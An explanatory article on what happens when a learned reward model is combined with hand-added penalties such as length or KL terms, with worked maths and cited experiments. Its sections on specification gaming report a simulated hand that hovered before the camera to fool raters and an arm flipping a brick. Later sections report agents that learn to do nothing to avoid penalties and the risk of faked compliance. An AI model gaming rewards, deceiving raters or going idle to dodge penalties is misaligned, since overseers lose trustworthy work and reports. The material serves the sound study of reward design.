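# When a Learned Objective and an Added Penalty Have Different Optima

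## What are learned objectives, and why do designers add penalties to them?

Many AI systems are trained by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to raise a score. The score is easy to write down for chess, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, so chatbot developers usually fit a second model to human judgements and use its output as the score. A score fitted to data in this way is a learned objective. It will contain mistakes, and designers often try to correct the ones they know about by adding another term, usually a penalty, such as a fixed number of points off for every hundred words. The system is then trained on the sum of the two, and the behaviour that scores best on the sum may be something the designer never had in mind.

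### Policies, rewards and losses

A policy is the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions or outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy it might learn is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Reinforcement learning searches for a better policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher reward. For a language model, an action is a whole response to a prompt, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible responses.

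Some engineers write the score as a loss instead of a reward. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent terms, except that designers want losses to be low and rewards to be high. If L is a loss, then R = −L is a reward, and minimising L is the same as maximising R. To discourage something, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward or add the same penalty to the loss, with identical effect.

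The optimum is the behaviour that scores best, meaning it has the highest reward or the lowest loss. Training pushes towards the optimum but does not always reach it.

### Fitting a reward to human choices

The reward in chess is 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one, and 0 for everything else. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to show how unusual such a simple reward is. Most settings have far too many situations to score one by one, and people's preferences about them are hard to put into a formula.

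People who can't define a good backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of comparison to train a simulated robot. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, which took them three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned to score clips in a way that fit the raters' choices, and the robot then trained on those scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach it a backflip. Developers of language models use the same method with written responses instead of clips, and they call the scoring network a reward model.

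The link between scores and choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the formula gives A a probability of about 0.73. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, so the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If the rater chose B, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect what raters tend to pick.

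Only the gap between the scores matters, so 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins. In the formula, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of being preferred by e, about 2.7. Anyone who subtracts a penalty from the learned score therefore has to decide how many points to subtract for a given amount of the penalised thing.

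### Where the errors come from

A reward model learns whatever features predict the choices, including some that have little to do with quality. Length is the best-studied example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of preference data and found that the longer response was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. This preference for length was mild in the data but much stronger in the reward models fitted to it. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

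A slight tilt toward longer responses in the training data can become a strong preference in a reward model. Singhal and colleagues tracked reward models' predictions on each pair of responses during training. The models were close to undecided on most pairs. The pairs they were confident about were largely those where the longer response had won, and most of their confident errors were predictions that the longer response would win when the rater had chosen the shorter one. The models therefore seem to have learned a shortcut from a fairly small set of easy examples. Balancing the lengths in the training data did not reliably fix this. On one dataset, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On another it vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that a good part of its accuracy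 had come from length.

Policies trained on these scores learned to write longer responses. On the dataset with the strongest correlation, the average length rose from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

Those were small models by current standards, and developers have since tried to clean up their preference data, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An unbiased model should score the correct answer higher equally often in both versions, but none of the five did. The oldest model favoured the padded answers, as earlier work would suggest, while several newer ones favoured brevity and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Fein and colleagues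 link this to the curated data that developers used to remove the bias towards length. A designer who added a length penalty to one of these newer models, assuming it still had the bias widely reported by 2023, would reinforce its existing error.

Length is only one such feature. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a note of doubt. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples of two language models that wrote longer responses, with more bold text and paragraph breaks, after being trained with an uncorrected reward model.

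Some errors arise because the formula misrepresents what the raters meant. Van Roy's example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiment favoured clips that showed progress up the ladder, presumably because the key came next. The fitting procedure treats every choice as a judgment of the clip itself, so it assigned the ladder value of its own, and the resulting policy climbed to the top rung and stopped there. The raters were reasonably judging where the clip was heading, which the model could not represent.

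### Terms that designers add by hand

One response to a bad reward model is to collect more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues did this throughout training, and they found that fresh feedback on the policy's current behaviour kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But raters cost money and time, and a penalty takes one line of code. The usual form is

$$\text{total reward} = r(x, y) - \lambda \, c(x, y)$$

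where x is the prompt or situation, y is what the system does, r is the learned objective, c measures whatever the designer wants less of, and λ is the penalty coefficient, a fixed number that sets how much the added term weighs against the learned one.

Designers often add a penalty to cancel an error they already know about. Singhal and colleagues added σ(1 − length/N) to the score, where N is a length they did not want responses to exceed and σ is a running measure of how widely the rewards were spread. A response half as long as N gains half of σ, and one twice as long as N loses a whole σ. Multiplying by σ is one way to keep the correction and the scores on a common scale as the scores change. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used a simpler penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per hundred tokens. They also observe that biases tend to surface only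 after training, so developers correct them one or a few at a time, and they argue that this is unavoidable for tasks without a checkable right answer.

A penalty can also add a rule that the data do not show. Rudner and Toner describe a robot that has to carry a mug from one place to another, fairly quickly, without breaking the mug or anything else. They call this intended objective the "ideal specification". The designer might actually write a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or for putting the mug in the wrong place. Comparisons between clips would teach the robot little about vases if no clip had a vase in it, so a written rule can supply something that the learned score lacks. But keeping a certain distance from objects is still a stand-in for not breaking them, and a robot could satisfy either one while failing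 at the other.

The most common added term in language-model training is more general and is meant to keep the policy near familiar behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore start from a model that already writes sensible text, the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities, multiplied by a coefficient β. In practice it is computed for each token as β(log π − log π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model gave to the token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the penalty for producing it is β × 0.69. If both models give it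 the same probability, the penalty is zero. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even when moving away would increase the reward. The KL penalty does not target length, flattery or any other specific trait. Developers use it in the hope that the reward model is most reliable on the kind of text the reference model already produces.

A penalty subtracts from the reward, so a system will still incur it whenever the gain in the rest of the reward is larger. A constraint sets a level that every solution has to meet, even if meeting it lowers the rest of the reward. The literature uses the two terms loosely, and Lambert calls the KL term a "constraint" in the same passage where he introduces it as a penalty.

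### Specification gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" in their 2020 post *Specification gaming*. Their first example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which Popov, Heess and colleagues were training a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another.

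The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. Popov and colleagues therefore added shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for partial progress. The reward was 1.00 for a finished stack and 0.25 for a grasp. The program counted a grasp whenever the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that the arm must then be holding it. In one version, the program mistakenly measured the height from the brick's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the brick upside down, which raised that face above 3 cm while the brick still sat on the table.

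The reward was a fixed amount for raising that face above 3 cm, although Krakovna and colleagues' account can leave the impression that it grew with height. Flipping the brick was the easiest way to earn it, and raising the face further by placing the upturned brick on top of the other one would have earned nothing more.

Retellings of this example tend to omit that a finished stack earned four times as much reward as a grasp. Based on the published figures, flipping was probably just the best behavior training had found so far, not the optimum of the full reward. Another failure from the same project looks more like a real conflict between reward terms. The arm would not stack the bricks because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. Popov and colleagues warn that a shaping reward "typically alters the solution to the optimization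 problem", sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not.

People wrote every part of the Lego reward by hand, but learned rewards can fail in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained on human comparisons to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, where it looked to the raters as if it were gripping the object.

They attribute such failures to the specification of the task, since the learning algorithm did what it was built to do. When one team wrote the whole reward, it is fairly clear where to look for the mistake. A learned objective with an added penalty is a harder case, because the learned part came from thousands of raters' choices and nobody wrote it down as a rule. If the learned score is highest for one behaviour and the penalty is lowest for another, researchers and commentators disagree about what a system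 trained on the sum of the two will do. They disagree at least as much about whether the designer, who chose the penalty and could have tested it against the learned score beforehand, should have foreseen the result.

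## What does a system do when the two terms have different optima?

The result depends on the shapes of the two terms as well as their weights. Suppose a system picks a number x to minimise f(x) + c g(x), where f is a loss learned from data, g is a hand-written penalty, and c is its coefficient. If f and g are lowest at different values of x, the minimum of the sum may lie between those values or at an extreme where one term has no influence. Language models need separate treatment because they spread probability over many answers instead of picking a single x.

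When both terms are smooth and the minimum lies inside the range of allowed values, the slope of the sum is zero there. Hence

$$\nabla f(x) = -c\,\nabla g(x)$$

where ∇ is the gradient, which is the ordinary slope if x is one number and the slope in every direction if x is many. At such a point, a tiny step that lowers g raises f by c times as much. If it raised f by less, taking the step would lower the sum, and x would not have been the minimum. At the minimum of f alone, the gradient of f is zero, so the equation can't hold there unless g happens to be flat too. Even a very small penalty therefore moves the optimum a little.

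The equation doesn't cover minima at the edge of the range, and it holds at maxima of the sum as well as minima.

### A compromise

As an illustration, let x be the length of a response in hundreds of words. The learned loss is f(x) = (x − 10)², which is lowest at 1,000 words, and the written penalty is g(x) = (x − 2)², which is lowest at 200. The gradient equation becomes 2(x − 10) = −2c(x − 2), and solving for x gives

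$$x = \frac{10 + 2c}{1 + c}$$

The optimum moves smoothly from 10 towards 2 as the coefficient c grows. It is 8 when c = 1/3, 6 when c = 1, and 4 when c = 3.

Now suppose the designer meant "at most 800 words". The learned loss falls until x = 10, so the best permitted value is x = 8, which only c = 1/3 produces. With a smaller coefficient, responses exceed the limit, while a larger one shortens them more than the limit requires. At c = 1, for example, the learned loss is 16 instead of 4.

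A correct coefficient does exist in this example because both functions are convex, or bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on a function's graph never passes below the graph. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove that in convex problems, under standard conditions, some fixed coefficient always recovers the answer that a stated limit would give. They add that designers rarely know what it is. The coefficient is not measured in words or in anything else the designer cares about, and it depends on the scale of the learned loss. If retraining the reward model doubled its losses, c = 1/3 would give a length of about 8.9, which is over the limit again.

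A different problem arises when the penalty is meant to cancel an error. Suppose the intended length is 7, but the learned optimum is 10 because the raters' choices favoured long answers. A coefficient of 0.6 corrects this, since (10 + 1.2)/1.6 = 7. On another kind of question, the learned optimum may already be 7, and the same coefficient gives (7 + 1.2)/1.6, or about 5.1. With c = 0.6, the penalty moves every answer 37.5% of the way from the learned optimum towards 2, whether or not that optimum was wrong. This kind of overcorrection is a risk with the newer reward models that favour brevity.

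### A jump

Other shapes allow no compromise. Ramirez and colleagues work through an example in which x lies between 0 and π/2, the loss is cos(x), and sin(x) must not exceed a chosen level between 0 and 1. Over this range cos(x) falls from 1 to 0 while sin(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the loss is lowest at π/2 and the penalised quantity is lowest at 0. If the level is 0.5, the best permitted value is π/6 (about 0.52), where sin(x) is exactly 0.5 and the loss is 0.87.

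A designer who uses a penalty instead of the limit minimises cos(x) + c sin(x). Here is the sum at three values of x for four values of c.

| c | Sum at x = 0 | Sum at x = π/6 | Sum at x = π/2 | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | π/2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.9 | π/2 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0 |

No value of c makes π/6 the optimum. For every c below 1, the optimum is π/2, the same as with no penalty, and it violates the limit. For every c above 1, the optimum is 0, which goes much further than the limit requires and has the worst possible loss. When c is exactly 1, 0 and π/2 are tied.

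No fixed coefficient can produce the required answer, because cos(x) and sin(x) both curve downwards over this range, like an arch, and so does any weighted sum of them. The sum is therefore lowest at one end of the range. It is 1 at the left end and c at the right, so the coefficient only determines which end is lower. Setting c to about 0.58 satisfies the gradient equation at π/6, but the sum is then highest there. Ramirez and colleagues reach the required answer by adjusting the coefficient during training.

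The example is adapted from Degrave and Korshunova's (2021) blog post *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, which explains the failure with a plot. Each achievable behaviour is a point, with its learned loss on the horizontal axis and its penalty on the vertical axis. For a fixed c, all points with the same total lie on a straight line. Minimising the total means sliding that line as far towards the bottom left as it can go while still touching an achievable point. Changing c only tilts the line.

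A string pulled tight along the underside of the achievable points would trace their convex envelope. The sliding line can come to rest only where the string touches the points. In the length example, the points form a curve that sags towards the bottom left, so the string follows it all the way and some coefficient reaches each compromise. In the cosine example, they form a quarter circle that bulges the other way, so the string runs straight between the two ends and touches no points in between.

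Text could plausibly have such a bulge. Suppose that a half-length answer is a full answer that stops before its conclusion. Its learned loss might be nearly as high as that of a one-line reply, while its length penalty would still be half that of the full answer. A fixed coefficient would then produce either the full answer or the one-line reply, and gradually raising it would change nothing for a while, then suddenly make the answers much shorter.

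Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves downhill from wherever it starts, which Degrave and Korshunova compare to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane. With c = 0.5, the arch peaks at about x = 0.46, so a run that starts to the left of the peak ends at 0, even though π/2 has the lower sum. Tuning the coefficient moves the peak and so changes how many starting points lead to each end, but training still can't settle at the values in between. Real problems probably have curves that sag in some places and bulge in others, in which case a small change to the coefficient can send training to a quite different part of the curve.

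The penalty's formula doesn't determine the shape of the curve. Degrave and Korshunova's two contrasting cases use the same losses and training method, and differ only in the model being trained. They consider it impossible in practice to inspect the curve for a neural network. Ramirez and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who knew the curve's shape near a required level would already have solved the constrained problem.

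It is hard to say how often this happens in practice, but steep responses to the coefficient do occur in experiments. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier on 400 points, half from each of two classes, and wanted its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. That requirement conflicts with accuracy, since only half the points belong to that class. They tried 20 coefficients between 0 and 100. No coefficient up to 1 raised the average above about 54%. The next value, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%, and 4.6 gave 89% with an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing. They concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 may well find a coefficient that hits the target, so the result is evidence that the average is sensitive to the coefficient, not that the target is impossible to hit, as it is in the cosine example.

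### A policy that spreads its probability

A policy that mixes several answers can achieve averages that no single answer achieves. In the cosine example, choosing 0 half the time and π/2 the other half gives an average sin(x) of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, well below the loss of 0.87 at π/6. But the policy breaks the limit half the time, so it is a solution only if the designer meant the limit to hold on average.

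Language models always spread their probability in this way, and the KL penalty affects how they do it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from what happens without it. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, or shares it among the top scorers if there is a tie. Adding the KL penalty with coefficient β gives the objective

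$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and its optimum has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The policy's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e raised to the power of reward over β, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting point and the reward as the evidence.

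The derivation, set out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), is the gradient equation again with one addition. Setting the slope with respect to each answer's probability to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

where μ is the same number for every answer and is there because the probabilities must sum to one. Rearranging, log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

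Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive. It cancels, however, when one answer's probability is divided by another's. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to study which answers survive training. For answers A and B,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

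A length penalty can change this ratio enough to make a wrong answer more likely than a correct one. Suppose that β = 1 and the reference model gives equal probability to two answers. One is careful and correct, with 300 tokens and a learned reward of 6. The other is confident and wrong, with 100 tokens and a learned reward of 5. Without a length penalty, the careful answer is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the wrong one, which gives it a 73% share of the two. If the designer subtracts 1 point per 100 tokens, the careful answer's score drops to 6 − 3 = 3 and the wrong one's to 5 − 1 = 4. The ratio is then e⁻¹, and the careful answer's share falls to 27%.

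The reward model ranked the two answers correctly throughout, but its one-point margin was smaller than the two-point difference in their length penalties. The two answers are equally likely at a penalty of 0.5 per 100 tokens, and a higher penalty favors the shorter one. How sharply the probabilities change around that point depends on β. The table gives the careful answer's share for different penalties and values of β.

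| Penalty per 100 tokens | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 27% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With β = 1 the policy compromises, and with β = 0.01 it jumps, much as in the cosine example. GX-Chen and colleagues note that differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so with β = 0.001 the policy has effectively one answer. They say low values of β are common in practice. A designer who tests a length penalty with a high β and then lowers β for the final run could therefore see a mild shift become a complete reversal without changing the penalty.

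The result also depends on the reference model. If it had favoured the careful answer by nine to one, the penalty would have cut that answer's share from 96% to 77%, leaving it still the usual response. GX-Chen and colleagues add that when two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model for any value of β.

A penalty changes nothing when it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any amount added to the reward that depends only on the prompt. If both answers had been 300 tokens long, each would have lost 3 points and the careful one would have kept its 73%. The length penalty has an effect only when competing answers differ in length, and those answers usually differ in other ways too.

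The scale of the learned reward matters here, as it did for the quadratic. Lamparth and colleagues observe that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. When there is also a length penalty, a change of scale can reverse the outcome. If the learned rewards were 18 and 15 instead of 6 and 5, the careful answer would lead by 3 points, the difference in penalties would still be 2 points, and the careful answer's probability would return to 73%.

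### When different optima do harm

Designers often want two terms with different optima. With a KL penalty, for example, the reward alone is highest when the policy repeats one answer, the penalty alone is lowest when training changes nothing, and developers want something in between. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because people would still not want a language model that produced only its single best text. Ramirez and colleagues object to fixed penalties but accept them for soft preferences of this kind.

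Whether a compromise is harmful therefore depends on why the designer added the penalty. In the length example, c = 0.6 moved the optimum from the learned value of 7 to 5.1. If the designer values brevity for its own sake and is willing to give up learned reward for it at that rate, 5.1 is the right answer. If the designer added the penalty only to cancel a bias towards length, 5.1 is a new error. The formula is the same in both cases, so the designer's reason can't be inferred from it.

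*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which matter equally to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible, because the robot cleans each room completely or not at all.

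Any two terms with different unique optima rank those two optima in opposite orders, so applying the test to a learned objective and its penalty only confirms that they conflict. It is more informative to compare the sum of the two terms with the intended objective. In the two-answer example, the intended objective and the learned reward both put the careful answer first, but the sum puts the wrong answer first. The test is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues show that if every randomised policy is allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant or they rank all policies identically. Almost any practical reward fails that standard, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. Even if a reversal exists somewhere among the possible policies, training won't necessarily find it.

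One term can override the other, as in the cosine example and the two-answer example with a low β. This failure is fairly easy to see, because responses either stay as long as before or collapse. Degrave and Korshunova warn that engineers can still miss it if they plot only the total loss. The curve then looks like that of a model whose coefficient needs more tuning, and they may do many runs looking for a setting that doesn't exist.

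A policy can also raise its score by changing a feature that neither term measures well. Suppose a response contains 100 tokens of padding and 100 tokens of caveats, and deleting either reduces the length penalty by 1 point. If padding doesn't affect the reward model's score but answers without caveats score half a point higher, deleting the caveats gains 1.5 points, while deleting the padding, which is what the designer wanted, gains only 1. The length penalty doesn't distinguish useful tokens from useless ones, and the reward model scores caveats wrongly. Lamparth and colleagues expect length penalties to discourage hedging for this reason, and they have observed such a shift in a trained language model.

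A smaller coefficient reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. At 0.4 points per 100 tokens, the careful answer in the two-answer example keeps a 55% share, but only because the reward model scores it a full point higher than the other answer. On a question where the margin is only half a point, the same penalty would cut the careful answer's share to 43%.

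## Why do penalised agents stop acting or undo their own work?

Agents, meaning systems that take a series of actions such as running commands or making phone calls, can completely avoid a penalty on forbidden actions by doing nothing. A chatbot penalised for length, by contrast, still has to answer. Only the reward for finishing the task gives the agent a reason to act, and it rarely receives that reward if it seldom finishes.

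Suppose a finished task earns 1 point, each violation subtracts λ points, and an attempt succeeds with probability p and contains v violations on average. The average score is p − λv for trying and 0 for doing nothing. With λ = 0.1 and two violations per attempt, trying scores better than doing nothing only if the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time. An agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts averages −0.15 points per attempt. With practice it might succeed nine times in ten without any violations, so doing nothing isn't the optimum of the combined reward and penalty. But training pushes the agent to stop trying, which keeps it from getting that practice.

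A common way of training language-model agents makes this worse. The training program runs several attempts at the same task, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the task rewards are all equal and have no effect. Suppose four failed attempts contain 3, 2, 1 and 0 violations. With λ = 0.1, their rewards are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0, and the average is −0.15. The attempt with no violations is furthest above the average. If the agent avoided violations in that attempt by doing nothing, training makes doing nothing more likely.

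### Penalising actions while rewarding outcomes

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the "inaction trap" and propose a method for avoiding it. They consider agents that make phone calls for people and must follow rules such as calling only during business hours. Breaking such a rule doesn't make the task fail, and may even help, so an agent can't learn the rule from a reward for the outcome alone.

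The method uses two programs. One checks whether the agent achieved the result, for example by running a test, and this check determines the outcome reward. The other checks each action against written rules. It penalises actions that break a rule and credits actions that meet an obligation, such as reading a file before overwriting it. The outcome reward is not a learned objective, but the added term can conflict with it in the same way. Training scales the two signals separately before combining them, so that neither dominates.

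Li and Shi tested a penalty on its own by training a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They penalised each step that produced an error and gave no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, which is to be expected because the objective didn't favour proofs and an agent that attempts nothing makes no errors. The results were less predictable when they also gave credit for good steps. Two runs still collapsed, while the third reached perfect success. Three other signals that contained no penalty kept the model working in every run.

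They draw four design rules from these and other experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every "unproductive step" by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and use the penalty only to influence how the agent acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action the designer wants instead. When Li and Shi removed the credits, learning was slower and less stable.
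4. Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the wanted action, and that it can't fake compliance.

A credit can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write had no effect, but the agent still received a success message. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely, but a single demonstration was enough for the agent to succeed on every new example. Li and Shi therefore begin training with a few scripted demonstrations and phase out the penalties and credits once the agent complies.

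The warning about faking comes partly from an experiment in which a model judged its own compliance and task success was zero in all three runs. With the written rules, task success averaged 0.33 (standard deviation 0.47), which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. Li and Shi nevertheless call the rules decisive in every run.

Agents trained with the full method completed most of their simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks and almost never broke a rule. Agents trained on outcomes alone also solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. TerminalBench is a more realistic test, in which an agent types real commands into an isolated computer. Over five runs on it with a 4-billion-parameter model, agents trained with penalties averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on outcomes alone. The penalised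 agents also took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4, so they had not avoided violations by giving up.

Task success was 0.097 with the penalties and 0.122 without them. Li and Shi treat these rates as equal because the difference is well within one standard deviation. But both rates are close to zero, and even half the success rate would have been within one standard deviation (0.076 for the agents without penalties). The experiment shows a large fall in harmful commands but gives little evidence of how much the penalties would reduce a capable agent's task success. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test a capable agent.

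Keeping an outcome reward doesn't always prevent an agent from learning to do nothing. On a benchmark of airline customer service, general rules such as "confirm before calling" made the agent stop acting within a few rounds of training, apparently with the outcome reward still in place, because making no calls was the easiest way to avoid unconfirmed ones. Rules drawn from the airline's own procedures and phased out early avoided this problem, but did no better on average than the outcome reward alone. Li and Shi argue that the general rules failed because they were unrelated to success on this benchmark. That explanation raises a doubt about their method, which is meant to teach rules, such as business hours, that are also unrelated to success.

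All of these tasks are stand-ins for live phone calls, and Li and Shi claim only that the mechanism should carry over, not the numbers. Li works for Pine AI, a company that builds such agents. According to the acknowledgements, an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction. Independent replication would therefore be more valuable than usual, though none of this makes the results wrong.

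### When penalties pile up

A similar collapse can happen when the main reward comes from data. The preprint *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes training a half-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. Krishnan and Evans rewarded each post for resembling past posts that had done well on Bluesky, with typical rewards between 0.1 and 0.8.

About 100 steps into an early run, the model wrote the same bare title and link in all eight attempts at each prompt. Krishnan and Evans suggest that it had discovered a "safe" answer. A simpler reading is that the eight rewards were identical, so each equalled their average and training had no signal to change the model's behaviour. When Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for similar responses, the model began repeating phrases within a single response, so they added penalties for repetition. With several penalties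 in force, the model began copying its prompt, and later the standing instructions that accompanied every example. They conclude that copying familiar text was safer than original writing, which risked several penalties at once.

That explanation is plausible, but the penalty figures don't fit together. The preprint lists these:

| Penalised feature | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Copying the prompt | 0.2 to 0.3 |
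| Similarity between responses | 0.1 |
| Repetition | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Suspicious patterns | 0.2 |
| Empty response | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.85 to 1.0 |

Krishnan and Evans report that a total penalty of 0.85 overwhelmed the rewards, but also that they fixed the problem by cutting the maximum total from 2.8 to 0.85. These claims contradict each other. They may have listed the reduced penalties by mistake, since going from 2.8 to 0.85 is a 70% cut, in line with the 60–75% they report for individual penalties.

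Even on that reading, the repaired system breaks the preprint's own "golden rule" that stacked penalties should not exceed half of typical positive rewards, which is 0.4 for a reward of 0.8. A code sample in the preprint adds to the confusion by scoring any response that contains the prompt at −1.0, which should have made copying one of the worst available choices. The preprint is reasonable evidence that separately chosen penalties can together dominate the main reward, but not good evidence for any particular ratio of penalty to reward.

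### Penalising change in general

Rule checkers need a list of bad actions, and nobody can list everything that a robot might damage while carrying a box across a room. Some researchers therefore penalise changes to the environment in general. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues write the total reward in a form equivalent to

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, d(s_{\text{new}};\, s_{\text{base}})$$

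Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s_new is the state that follows. The designer compares s_new with a baseline state, s_base, and the function d measures how far apart the two states are. A suitable λ should let the agent break eggs to make an omelette, because the task reward is large, but not let it break a vase to save a few steps.

Their measure of distance, relative reachability, depends on which states the agent could still get to. If it would take N steps to reach state x, the reachability of x is γ raised to the power N, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If the agent can't reach x at all, the reachability is 0. The penalty is the average loss over all states:

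$$d(s_{\text{new}}; s_{\text{base}}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s_{\text{base}};x)-R(s_{\text{new}};x),\,0\big)$$

where |S| is the number of states and R is reachability. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases removes far more states. A cruder measure asks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it gives the same maximum penalty in both cases. In one experiment, an agent with the cruder penalty pushed a box into a corner, where it was stuck for good, because every way of moving the box cost the same.

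Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of its ability to reach states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses the reward

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and Q_i(s, a) is the best future score the agent could get on a side goal i after taking action a. The side goals can be random. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, including, with luck, the one the designer forgot to write down. In their experiments, five random goals were enough to discourage side effects.

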